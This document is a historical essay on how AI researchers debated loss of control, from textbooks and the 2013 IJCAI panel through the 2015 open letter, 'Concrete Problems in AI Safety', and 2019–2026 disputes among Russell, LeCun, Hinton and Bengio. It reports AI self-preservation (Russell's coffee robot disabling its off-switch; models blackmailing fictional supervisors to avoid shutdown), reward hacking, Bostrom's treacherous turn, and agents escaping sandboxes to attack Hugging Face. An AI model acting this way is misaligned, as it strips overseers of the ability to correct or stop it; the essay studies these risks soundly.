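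The slides don't answer these questions, and they begin with a reason to be cautious about forecasts. In July 1958 The New York Times reported that the US Navy expected an early neural-network machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. After that example, textbook authors could reasonably hesitate to tell students what superintelligent machines would do. Russell and Norvig had avoided this problem in 2010 by describing how a system could fail, without saying when anyone would build it.

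Books on particular techniques vary more. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, became a standard introduction to neural networks. It has chapters on mathematics, training methods and generative models, but none on social effects or control. The omission does not mean that the three writers never thought about these subjects. Goodfellow later contributed writing to the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's book, and Bengio became one of the best-known people warning about advanced AI.

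Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had a more direct reason to discuss control, because their subject is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as it can. At the end of the second edition of *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they warn that such systems can find unexpected and even dangerous ways to get reward, and they cite Wiener's use of "The Monkey's Paw". The discussion is short, but students reach it after learning how to write a reward function, so they can see how easily they might write a bad one.

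Simon Prince ended *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) with a chapter on ethics. It covers aligning a system's objectives with human values, bias, systems whose reasoning people cannot follow, deliberate misuse, employment and the concentration of power. Much of the chapter concerns systems already in use. A student who had also read Goodfellow's 2016 book would have noticed that the consequences of AI had become a normal subject for a technical textbook, but that human extinction was still not one.

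In 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook devoted to these problems. He discusses malicious use, competitive races, accidents caused by poorly run organisations, and AI systems that escape control. He also draws on safety engineering, the study of how to keep failures in systems such as aircraft and power stations from becoming disasters, and includes a chapter on governance. The book gives students far more help in thinking about what laboratories and governments should do than Russell and Norvig's three and a half pages do. But students will usually come across such a book only if they choose a course on safety, whereas a section in a general textbook can reach students who have never thought about the subject.

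### What lecturers actually teach

Instructors may not have taught everything that textbook authors thought students should learn. In 2003 Russell and Norvig estimated that each of their 27 chapters needed about a week of lectures, so the whole book would take two semesters. They suggested that instructors choose chapters to suit their own interests. A lecturer with a fourteen-week semester would have to leave out about half the book, and might well omit the final chapters, which cover philosophy and ethics. Moving some of the discussion of risk into the introductory chapter in 2020 probably exposed more students to it than adding pages at the end would have.

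The surviving slides from one course show how slowly material can reach a classroom. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Koenig, 2019) is a set of slides on the third edition's section about ethics and risks, prepared for students at the University of Southern California. Koenig marked the slides as new and asked for corrections, nearly ten years after that edition appeared. They open with consumer products and Amazon's warehouse robots rather than an intelligence explosion. One lecturer's slides cannot show what happened in other courses, and Koenig may have discussed the subject in earlier years without slides.

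Counts of course reading lists have a similar limitation. Five Books' *Artificial Intelligence*, a page recommending Russell and Norvig's textbook, says the book is among the top-ranked AI textbooks in the Open Syllabus Project, which collects university syllabuses. That is good evidence that lecturers assign the book, but one would need their weekly schedules, exercises and examinations to find out whether they teach its pages on loss of control. Lecturers can assign the book and stop before its last chapters, or assign *Deep Learning* and add an article by Russell.

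## Safety enters the research agenda, 2013 to 2017

In August 2013 Russell took the question from his 1995 textbook to IJCAI in Beijing, where he organised and chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What if We Succeed?" It was held on a Friday afternoon, after the last of the contributed talks. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalls that the hall was full, and fuller than for many of the plenary lectures, although several of the speakers had wondered whether the audience would have gone sightseeing.

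### The panel in Beijing

The four speakers were Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath; Henry Kautz, a recent president of AAAI; Sebastian Thrun, who had sat on the AAAI panel in 2009; and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to humanity's survival. The AAAI panel had included nobody from such a group.

Russell's slides, *The Future of AI*, begin with the reasons for doing AI, including researchers' belief that they can succeed. He wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last event in ...". He then asked what paths AI would take, what the best and worst plausible cases were, whether researchers could affect the outcome, whether the solutions were technical or societal, and what to do now.

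Sandberg was the most worried. He saw no reason to think human intelligence was a ceiling. He called the risk "potentially terminal", though he thought the benefits could be just as large. He wanted research on how to turn human values into code and on whether an intelligence explosion was likely. He expected plenty of easy progress because so few people had worked on safety.

Kautz thought that all predictions about AI would be wrong, including his own. One of his scenarios starts with robot companions for the elderly and ends with people preferring robots as life partners and dying out voluntarily, after which the rest of the biosphere recovers. In *The one sure prediction*, he argued that we can't see the future coming until it is almost upon us, so there is only a short time in which to change it. If he is right, researchers who wait for a clearer view will use up the time they need to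 act. They would then do better to decide beforehand what to do when the signs appear, though Kautz doesn't draw this conclusion in his slides.

Bryson thought that AI was already succeeding and that the important choices were about design. In *We're Already Succeeding & It's Already Scary / Wonderful*, Bryson argued that because people build robots and determine their goals, they can decide whether a robot suffers when its owner neglects it, and that they ought to build robots to which they owe nothing. This is a good answer to anyone who expects robots to resent their position, but not to Wiener's worry about giving machines the wrong purposes.

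Bryson remembers that Thrun was extremely optimistic and perhaps wanted people not to be afraid. The panel also argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One of the optimists said that catastrophes destroy only some groups of people, and Bryson replied that the groups were getting bigger. When an audience member asked for recommendations, Russell said, as far as Bryson could recall, that AI researchers should think hard and get their act together, as scientists working on biological weapons had done under President Nixon. She wasn't sure that Kautz, Sandberg or Thrun had a specific recommendation, although Sandberg's slides contain several.

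### Why researchers changed their minds

The full hall shows that AI researchers were curious, but not necessarily that they were worried. About five years after co-chairing the AAAI panel, Selman noticed a change in sentiment "among a good fraction of AI researchers." He gave no figures, but he attributed the change to machine perception finally beginning to work.

It mattered because researchers had spent fifty years developing methods for reasoning, searching and planning on the assumption that something else would supply the program with a description of its surroundings. A planning program could work out how to fetch a cup from a cluttered kitchen if somebody typed in the position of the cup, the table and every obstacle. Nobody could do that for a real kitchen in which people kept moving things. Once a neural network could produce those positions from camera images, decades of earlier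 work became useful outside the laboratory. Selman expected that combining neural networks with the older methods would be a "game changer". He also pointed to commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale the field had never seen.

Selman cautioned that programs still lacked common sense. He gave the example "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", in which a reader knows at once that "it" is the table. More of his colleagues now thought that human-level AI was approaching, but they had no consensus on what to do about it. The geneticists had been able to ban certain experiments and contain others. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but not the underlying technologies, since face recognition already existed and driverless cars needed autonomy. He preferred building safeguards into the systems,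 such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program that monitors the main one.

### Two warnings in 2014

In April 2014 Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in The Huffington Post, which the British newspaper The Independent also ran. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, highlights their claim that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever".

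The four men compared humanity's attitude to AI with a casual reply to aliens who had announced that they were coming. Russell's slides from about the same time, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, present this as an exchange of emails. A superior civilisation warns that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. The comparison assumes a known arrival date, whereas most of the disagreement about AI was over whether anyone could predict one.

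Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence* that July. He argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and he built on Omohundro's account of the drives such a machine would have. He also argued that a machine whose goals conflict with ours has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It would stop cooperating only once people could no longer do either. He called this a "treacherous turn". If he is right, a machine's good behaviour in laboratory tests is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

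Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in the journal *Futures*, thought it raised the standard of a debate that had mostly taken place in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books, but several leading researchers attacked its premises.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation that Tegmark had helped found the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together AI researchers and people who worried about AI. The conference led to an open letter on 11 January, first signed by more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk.

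Thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), including the three founders of DeepMind and the best-known researchers in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Horvitz, Selman, Mitchell and Boden, who had all been on the AAAI panel, also signed, as did Yudkowsky and Omohundro, whom AAAI had left out.

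They could all sign because the letter called for so little. It proposed more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not mention extinction, superintelligence or human-level machines. A signature is therefore good evidence that somebody thought such research respectable, but almost no evidence of what they thought would happen if AI succeeded. The signatories, who included many leaders of the field, also agreed that AI research had so far "focused largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose", which is close to Russell's milder complaint about his field.

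Four days later Elon Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research grants, which the institute would administer, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. In July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, some of it from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Researchers at Berkeley and Oxford received grants to study how machines could learn people's preferences by watching them. Other grants funded work on machines that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control of weapons. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a policy research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together. The total was large for a subject that had hardly any funding but small by the industry's standards, since Google had reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind in 2014.

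### Verification, validity, security and control

The letter came with a list of research topics that Russell drafted with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford. AAAI's *AI Magazine* published the final version as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). It covers economics, law and ethics as well as computer science, and splits the technical work into four problems.

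Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its formal specification, a precise description of what it should do. Programmers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system. A learning robot is harder to verify because it changes as it learns and because its designers know only part of the environment it will work in.

Validity is the problem that a system may meet its specification and still do something nobody wanted. The example, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible. Suppose it earns a point for each gram and there are 50 grams on the floor. Cleaning the floor once earns it 50 points, but dumping the dirt and cleaning it up nine more times brings the total to 500. A proof that the robot meets its specification would not reveal the fault, because the fault is in the specification, which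 should have rewarded a clean floor.

Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating a system. Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software, showed in 2014 how much damage one flaw could do. Russell and colleagues suggested that better-verified software would have fewer such flaws.

Control concerns what people can do if they find that they built a system wrong after it is already running. An everyday example is a driverless car that has to return control to a human driver, who may not be paying attention.

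Unusually, Russell and colleagues then considered the same four problems for machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes much harder if a machine can rewrite itself. Suppose the machine will replace itself with a new version only if it can prove that everything the new version proves is true. If the new version reasons by the same rules, the machine has to prove that its own rules never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot do this. Russell and colleagues did not know whether there was a way round the obstacle.

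"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" proposed security research on "containers" for machines that could not yet be trusted. In its section on control, it cited Omohundro's argument that an AI system would have reason to resist being switched off, and called for work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or changes to their goals. The AAAI panel had not addressed that argument, but six years later AAAI's magazine published this recommendation for research on it.

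Russell and colleagues justified this research by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their homes even if they think a fire is unlikely, and likewise a small chance of human-level AI would justify a modest amount of research. The comparison works as a reply to people who think human-level AI is improbable. But insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and a policy pays out when one does. Nobody in 2015 could say how likely human-level AI was or whether the research would help if it came.

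Some people called the agenda "anti-AI". Russell and colleagues rejected this in their conclusion and wrote that researchers have a duty to make sure AI's impact is beneficial. The January 2015 draft, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), contains no such defence, so they presumably added it because of the reaction that year. Russell gave a better reply in his slides, where he said of controlling AI, "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" People who work on nuclear fusion regard containing the reaction as part of their job, and nobody accuses them of opposing fusion. Russell wanted AI researchers to think of control in the same way.

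### The cleaning robot

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley went much further in making safety look like ordinary engineering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covers accidents, meaning unintended, harmful behaviour caused by badly designed machine-learning systems. They described five kinds, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example.

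| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way | The objective leaves out other things people care about |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | A trick satisfies the objective |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out somebody's phone with the sweet wrappers | People can't check its judgement often enough |
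| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop | It learns by trial, and some errors are very costly |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Conditions differ from those in training |

The vase shows how hard the problems behind these everyday examples are. The designers could subtract points for breaking it, but an office contains thousands of things a robot might damage, and they cannot list them all. If they instead penalised any change to the room, the robot would try to stop other people from changing it too. They could avoid this by penalising only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

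Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for having influence over its surroundings. One existing measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can reliably choose between. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes scores very low on that measure because it offers only two outcomes. A robot penalised for its influence might even smash the vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

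None of this was entirely new. In 1972 McCarthy had described a hypothetical machine that controls its designer to get him to press a reward button, and a robot that blinds itself to avoid seeing dirt is a simpler case of the same problem. By 2016, however, researchers could study the problem experimentally, and a graduate student could train a small simulated robot with a faulty reward and watch what it did.

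Amodei and his colleagues chose this approach deliberately. Public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent machines, and they thought such scenarios were unnecessary and likely to lead to speculative discussions that "lack precision". Researchers who thought human-level AI was a century away could still want to stop a robot from breaking things. They could describe the problem in terms they already used, test a solution and publish the result without conceding that their field endangered humanity. It surely helped that Amodei and his colleagues built machine-learning systems themselves, which made them hard to dismiss as outsiders.

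### What the recasting left out

Amodei and colleagues expected the same problems to become more important as AI grew more capable, so work on the cleaning robot would also help prepare for stronger machines. That is plausible for reward hacking, which a more capable machine would presumably be better at, but doubtful for Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well because it is being watched. A cleaning robot is too simple to do this, so experiments on it cannot show whether a safeguard would work on a machine that does. Amodei and colleagues mentioned machines resisting shutdown only briefly, in their discussion of side effects, although Russell and colleagues had treated it as central to the problem of control.

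If an office robot breaks a vase, its owners can replace the vase, correct the reward and run the robot again, as engineers do with most technologies. Wiener's example of a machine that directs a nuclear war was frightening because its operators would have no chance to correct it and try again.

*Concrete Problems* also set politics aside, supporting work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy but leaving it to others. Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, thought this was typical of the discussion of superintelligence, which treated the danger as a technical problem and took the economic system for granted. He imagined that engineers had solved alignment and that firms used superintelligent machines to grow as fast as possible. Firms that paid less in wages, dividends and taxes would keep more of their earnings and outgrow the rest, so people could end up with nothing even though every machine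 did what its firm required. This result depends on the large assumption that governments would hardly interfere. But he was right that a machine can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm everybody else. His criticism is fairer to *Concrete Problems* than to the priorities document, whose first topic is the effect of AI on jobs and inequality.

Later researchers broadened the subject again. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 focus on accidents with a later survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who also counted AI's effects on society and the monitoring of AI systems as part of safety.

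Both agendas stop short of a plan, since neither settles how many of these faults a laboratory must fix before it goes ahead.

### The official agendas

The Stanford study that Horvitz had started in 2014 was supposed to examine whether people could lose control of superintelligent machines. A panel led by Peter Stone, who had been on the AAAI panel, published the study's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. The panel looked at eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, health care, policing and entertainment. It found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and it did not expect anyone to build machines with long-term goals of their own in the near future. It worried more that fear and suspicion would slow the technology down or drive it underground. The panel dismissed the danger from human-level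 AI only as far as 2030, and left most of the study's hundred years to later panels.

In October 2016 a committee of the White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing safety, security and privacy problems, and fund long-term research.

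The committee's reason for deferring the issue is sound for research funding. It is weaker for anything that takes years to arrange and is useful only if the fears are justified, such as an agreement with other countries about when to stop. The committee did recommend that officials watch for milestones that would show general AI getting closer, and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one. This was only half of what Kautz's argument about timing requires, because nobody had decided what officials should do once they knew the moment had come.

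Government officials took the subject more seriously in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* than in the policy report released at the same time. They listed general-purpose AI as research worth funding. In a short passage on long-term safety, they considered systems that repeatedly rewrite their own software, and asked for ways to confine such systems during testing, check that they kept to their designers' goals and teach them what their users value. These are close to the long-term topics that Russell and colleagues had proposed within the previous two years, in an agenda from a conference of worried researchers. The plan treats human-level AI as something to study, but it included no budget for that research.

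In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its next conference at Asilomar, where the geneticists and the AAAI panel had met earlier. In one session Tegmark put Russell's old question to Musk, Bostrom, Selman, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and others. He asked what would probably happen if people succeeded in building human-level AI, and what the panelists would like to happen (33rd Square, *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence*, 2017).

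The participants also voted on a list of principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. The last five of these Asilomar AI Principles concern the longer term and address human-level AI directly. The participants agreed that nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, that systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled, and that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity rather than one country or organisation. Under another principle, catastrophic and existential risks must be subject to "planning and mitigation efforts" in proportion to their expected impact.

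Many of the field's leaders had publicly endorsed the view that the field needed a plan. But no agency had the power over AI companies that the NIH had over the geneticists, and the principles did not assign the planning to anyone.

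## The dispute among leading researchers, 2014 to 2026

Researchers could sign the open letter of January 2015 without believing that advanced AI was dangerous. LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, signed it and has argued ever since that people have little to fear from a machine takeover. Other well-known researchers agreed with him, though often for different reasons.

### Overpopulation on Mars

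Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel in 2009, was leading research at the Chinese company Baidu by 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might have to deal with either problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it now. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs, for instance, had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world but still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it.

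Ng also thought the worry did harm. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he complained that policymakers were already spending resources on "a phantom" when the real problem was the loss of jobs.

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that when to start work depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. He argued that if astronomers found an asteroid that was going to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending huge sums on more capable AI. He compared their work instead to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

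Unlike the asteroid, human-level AI has no known arrival date, but that uncertainty doesn't make waiting safer. Suppose that safety methods would take 30 years to develop, and that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 20, 50 or 100 years. Researchers who start today will finish in time in two of the three cases, but those who wait 30 years will finish in time only if AI takes 100 years.

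This calculation assumes that early work is useful. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared such work to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. This is a better objection than saying that human-level AI is far off, and McCarthy had made a similar point in 1972. But it became much weaker in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues described safety problems that a graduate student could study in a simulated robot.

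The Stanford panel went further than Ng in its 2016 report, writing that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He noted that the panel gave no argument for the claim, and he suspected that its members were defending their field against what they saw as an attack.

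Ng still rejects talk of extinction, but he now gives different reasons. In 2015 he did not know how anyone could work on the problem productively. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that at a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, he discussed an attack that July by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. He called the incident a set of engineering problems. He said engineers had made aeroplanes fairly safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and "we are now in the middle of that process with AI".

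The aviation argument holds only if people can investigate and try again after every serious failure, whether or not human-level AI is far away. People could do this after the attack on Hugging Face, but Wiener had worried about failures that would not leave them that chance.

### Horns and coffee

LeCun's main objection would hold even if human-level AI were close. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence no more creates this drive than horns do, and that intelligence and dominance seem to go together because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain status. Orangutans are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and female elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy. Since AI systems did not evolve by natural selection,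 they would have no survival instinct unless somebody gave them one.

Russell answered in an online exchange, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. "Instrumental convergence" is another name for Omohundro's argument about drives. Russell illustrated it with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. The coffee is worth one point, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot ignores that person, its expected score is 0.99. If it has a button that disables the person, pressing it raises the expected score to 1, so the robot presses it even without a built-in survival instinct.

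Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they fight back. If retaliation would stop the robot 5% of the time, pressing the button is worth only 0.95, so the robot does better to leave it alone. This is correct, but it makes people's safety depend on the robot being weak, because a robot facing less than a 1% risk of retaliation would still press the button.

LeCun thought nobody would build such a robot. He expected designers to put safeguards into its objective, just as they put brakes in cars, and to keep a way to add more. If the safeguards failed, people could attack the machine physically, or build a second machine solely to neutralise it. He argued that the second machine would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He thought Russell's problem would arise only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough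 to build a superintelligent machine but "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it a bad objective with no safeguards.

Even with a penalty for pressing the button, designers would still have to anticipate the robot's other options, as with Omohundro's chess machine. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun could fairly say that they had noticed and changed it, but they were able to do so because a program that ranks posts cannot stop engineers from changing it.

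Bengio, who was trying to mediate, doubted that a second machine acting as a guardian would be a simple solution. When researchers train one neural network to judge another, the judge tends to be biased, and an image generator trained against a judge that never changes ends up producing a single kind of picture. The guardian could therefore have an alignment problem of its own. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, a figure nobody had calculated, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. They all agreed that a machine with a bad objective could do harm, but disagreed about how likely people were to build one and fail to correct it.

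Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun considers the recent incidents with rogue agents "totally preventable". He said OpenAI's agents did exactly what people had asked, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". LeCun offers this as reassurance, but Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that follow their instructions and do damage their owners never intended.

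LeCun's explanation also weakens his 2019 argument, in which he assumed that people who could build very capable machines would be competent enough to make them safe. He now says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He can reply that today's agents are far from superintelligent and that better engineers would have contained them. That is a good defence of the claim that people could make such machines safe, but it gives less reason for confidence that they will.

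TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, mentions reports that models in controlled simulations tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown. Nobody had deliberately given these models a survival instinct, but they had learned from human writing, in which threatened people often behave this way, and the researchers had set up the situations to see what the models would do. The reports are some evidence against the claim that self-preservation appears only when someone builds it in, but they don't show that Russell's calculation produces it.

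LeCun's argument about dominance doesn't depend on long timelines, but his confidence that people will have time to learn from their mistakes partly does. According to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), a French trade-press article, he expects AI to reach the level of a rat and then a dog before it reaches human level. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he says that language "turns out to be easy" for machines, but the physical world is not. No robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice.

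LeCun is nevertheless trying to close the gap himself. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, in late 2025 to build "world models", systems that predict the consequences of actions. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion, and that he hopes its approach might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". If it does, the long timeline on which part of his optimism rests will shorten.

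### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began warning that the technology might destroy humanity.

Bengio's views had been closer to Russell's than LeCun's were. In the 2019 exchange he already accepted that machines might one day defeat people's attempts to give them safe objectives, though "probably not in the near future", and he wanted more research. His views later changed mainly on how soon human-level AI might arrive. He had expected it to take decades or centuries, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March, he thought it might take between a few years and two decades. He also wrote that summer about how hard it is for a researcher to accept that his life's work might be harmful.

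Hinton announced in May 2023 that he had left Google. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that he left mainly to criticise the company freely. Hinton denied this at the time, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

He had believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and had assumed that neural networks would improve as researchers made them more like the brain. By 2023 he suspected that digital networks had an advantage over brains. Thousands of identical copies of a network can study different data and then combine what they have learned by sharing the changes to their connections, whereas people have to explain things to each other in sentences. GPT-4 also seemed to him to know far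 more than any person, though he estimated that it had only about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. He took this as a sign that its method of learning might be better than ours.

The ability of copies to share what they learn is a good reason to expect machines to learn quickly, but no reason to expect them to turn on people. Hinton bases that concern on the argument about subgoals that Russell had made to LeCun. NDTV Profit reports that he repeated it in September 2026, warning that AI could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people even without a bad actor. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20% and has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

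Neither man had built a career on such warnings, so their change of mind was more informative than another warning from Yudkowsky would have been. Their reasons also show how much the earlier lack of concern had depended on the belief that superhuman machines were far off. Both had known for years that people worried about such machines, and they became alarmed when they thought the machines might be close. But not every expert drew the same conclusion from the evidence. LeCun had studied the same systems and still thought they lacked an understanding of the physical world.

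### Three public statements

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. Hinton did not sign, and later said he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left his job. LeCun rejected the letter's premise. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

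Some researchers whose work the letter cited also criticized it. Timnit Gebru had left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. She and her three main co-authors on that paper replied that the signatories were focusing on imaginary future minds and ignoring how existing companies exploited workers, took data and concentrated power.

In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, reproduced in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 people had signed it by early June, including Hinton, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, according to the Korean newspaper 중앙일보's interview with LeCun, *"AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다"…'딥러닝 아버지' 반기*. LeCun told the newspaper that he had never believed,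 even for a second, that a superintelligent system would destroy humanity.

The Future of Life Institute organised another statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. They were an unusually varied group that included the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

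| Date | What the signatories wanted | Hinton | Bengio | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No | Yes | No | No |
| May 2023 | Recognition of extinction risk as a global priority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until people met two conditions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

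The heads of the three companies signed only the statement that required no action from them. The 2025 statement comes closest to a plan because it specifies conditions for lifting the ban, but it leaves out who would enforce the ban and how to measure scientific consensus.

### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Gebru thinks the companies benefit from such statements. At a conference in June 2023, according to Swoboda and colleagues, she called the talk of existential threat a diversion by people who were investing heavily in the same technology. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that concentrating on this "dramatic idea" distracts from things that matter now. On this view, the urgent problems include misinformation, biased decisions and the loss of privacy. The objection does not depend on how soon the speculative danger might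 arrive, since resources spent on it are unavailable for existing dangers.

Swoboda and colleagues turned the objection into a formal argument and tested its premises. They accept that investment rose along with talk of extinction. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They also note that many academics and people from civil society signed the 2023 statement alongside executives. They have some interest in the outcome, because Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, but they did find a real weakness in the causal claim.

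Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the claim directly. In experiments published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic AI risks. These participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that worrying about one doesn't make readers worry less about the other. It doesn't show whether the two concerns compete for a legislature's time or a foundation's money, which are more limited.

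Mitchell also thinks the danger is unlikely. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), she replied to Russell's book that fears of superhuman AI rest on flawed intuitions about intelligence. She told *El País* that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argues that any program clever enough to subvert society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that the machine might understand the trouble perfectly well and still give it no weight, just as a self-driving car doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 when it becomes a better driver.

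Modern language models support Mitchell and Brooks's point about understanding. A chatbot can explain why it would be wrong to kill everyone to solve a mathematical problem, so a brilliant machine with no idea what people care about now looks less plausible. But the models in the blackmail simulations were trained in a similar way, so understanding human values well does not guarantee good behaviour.

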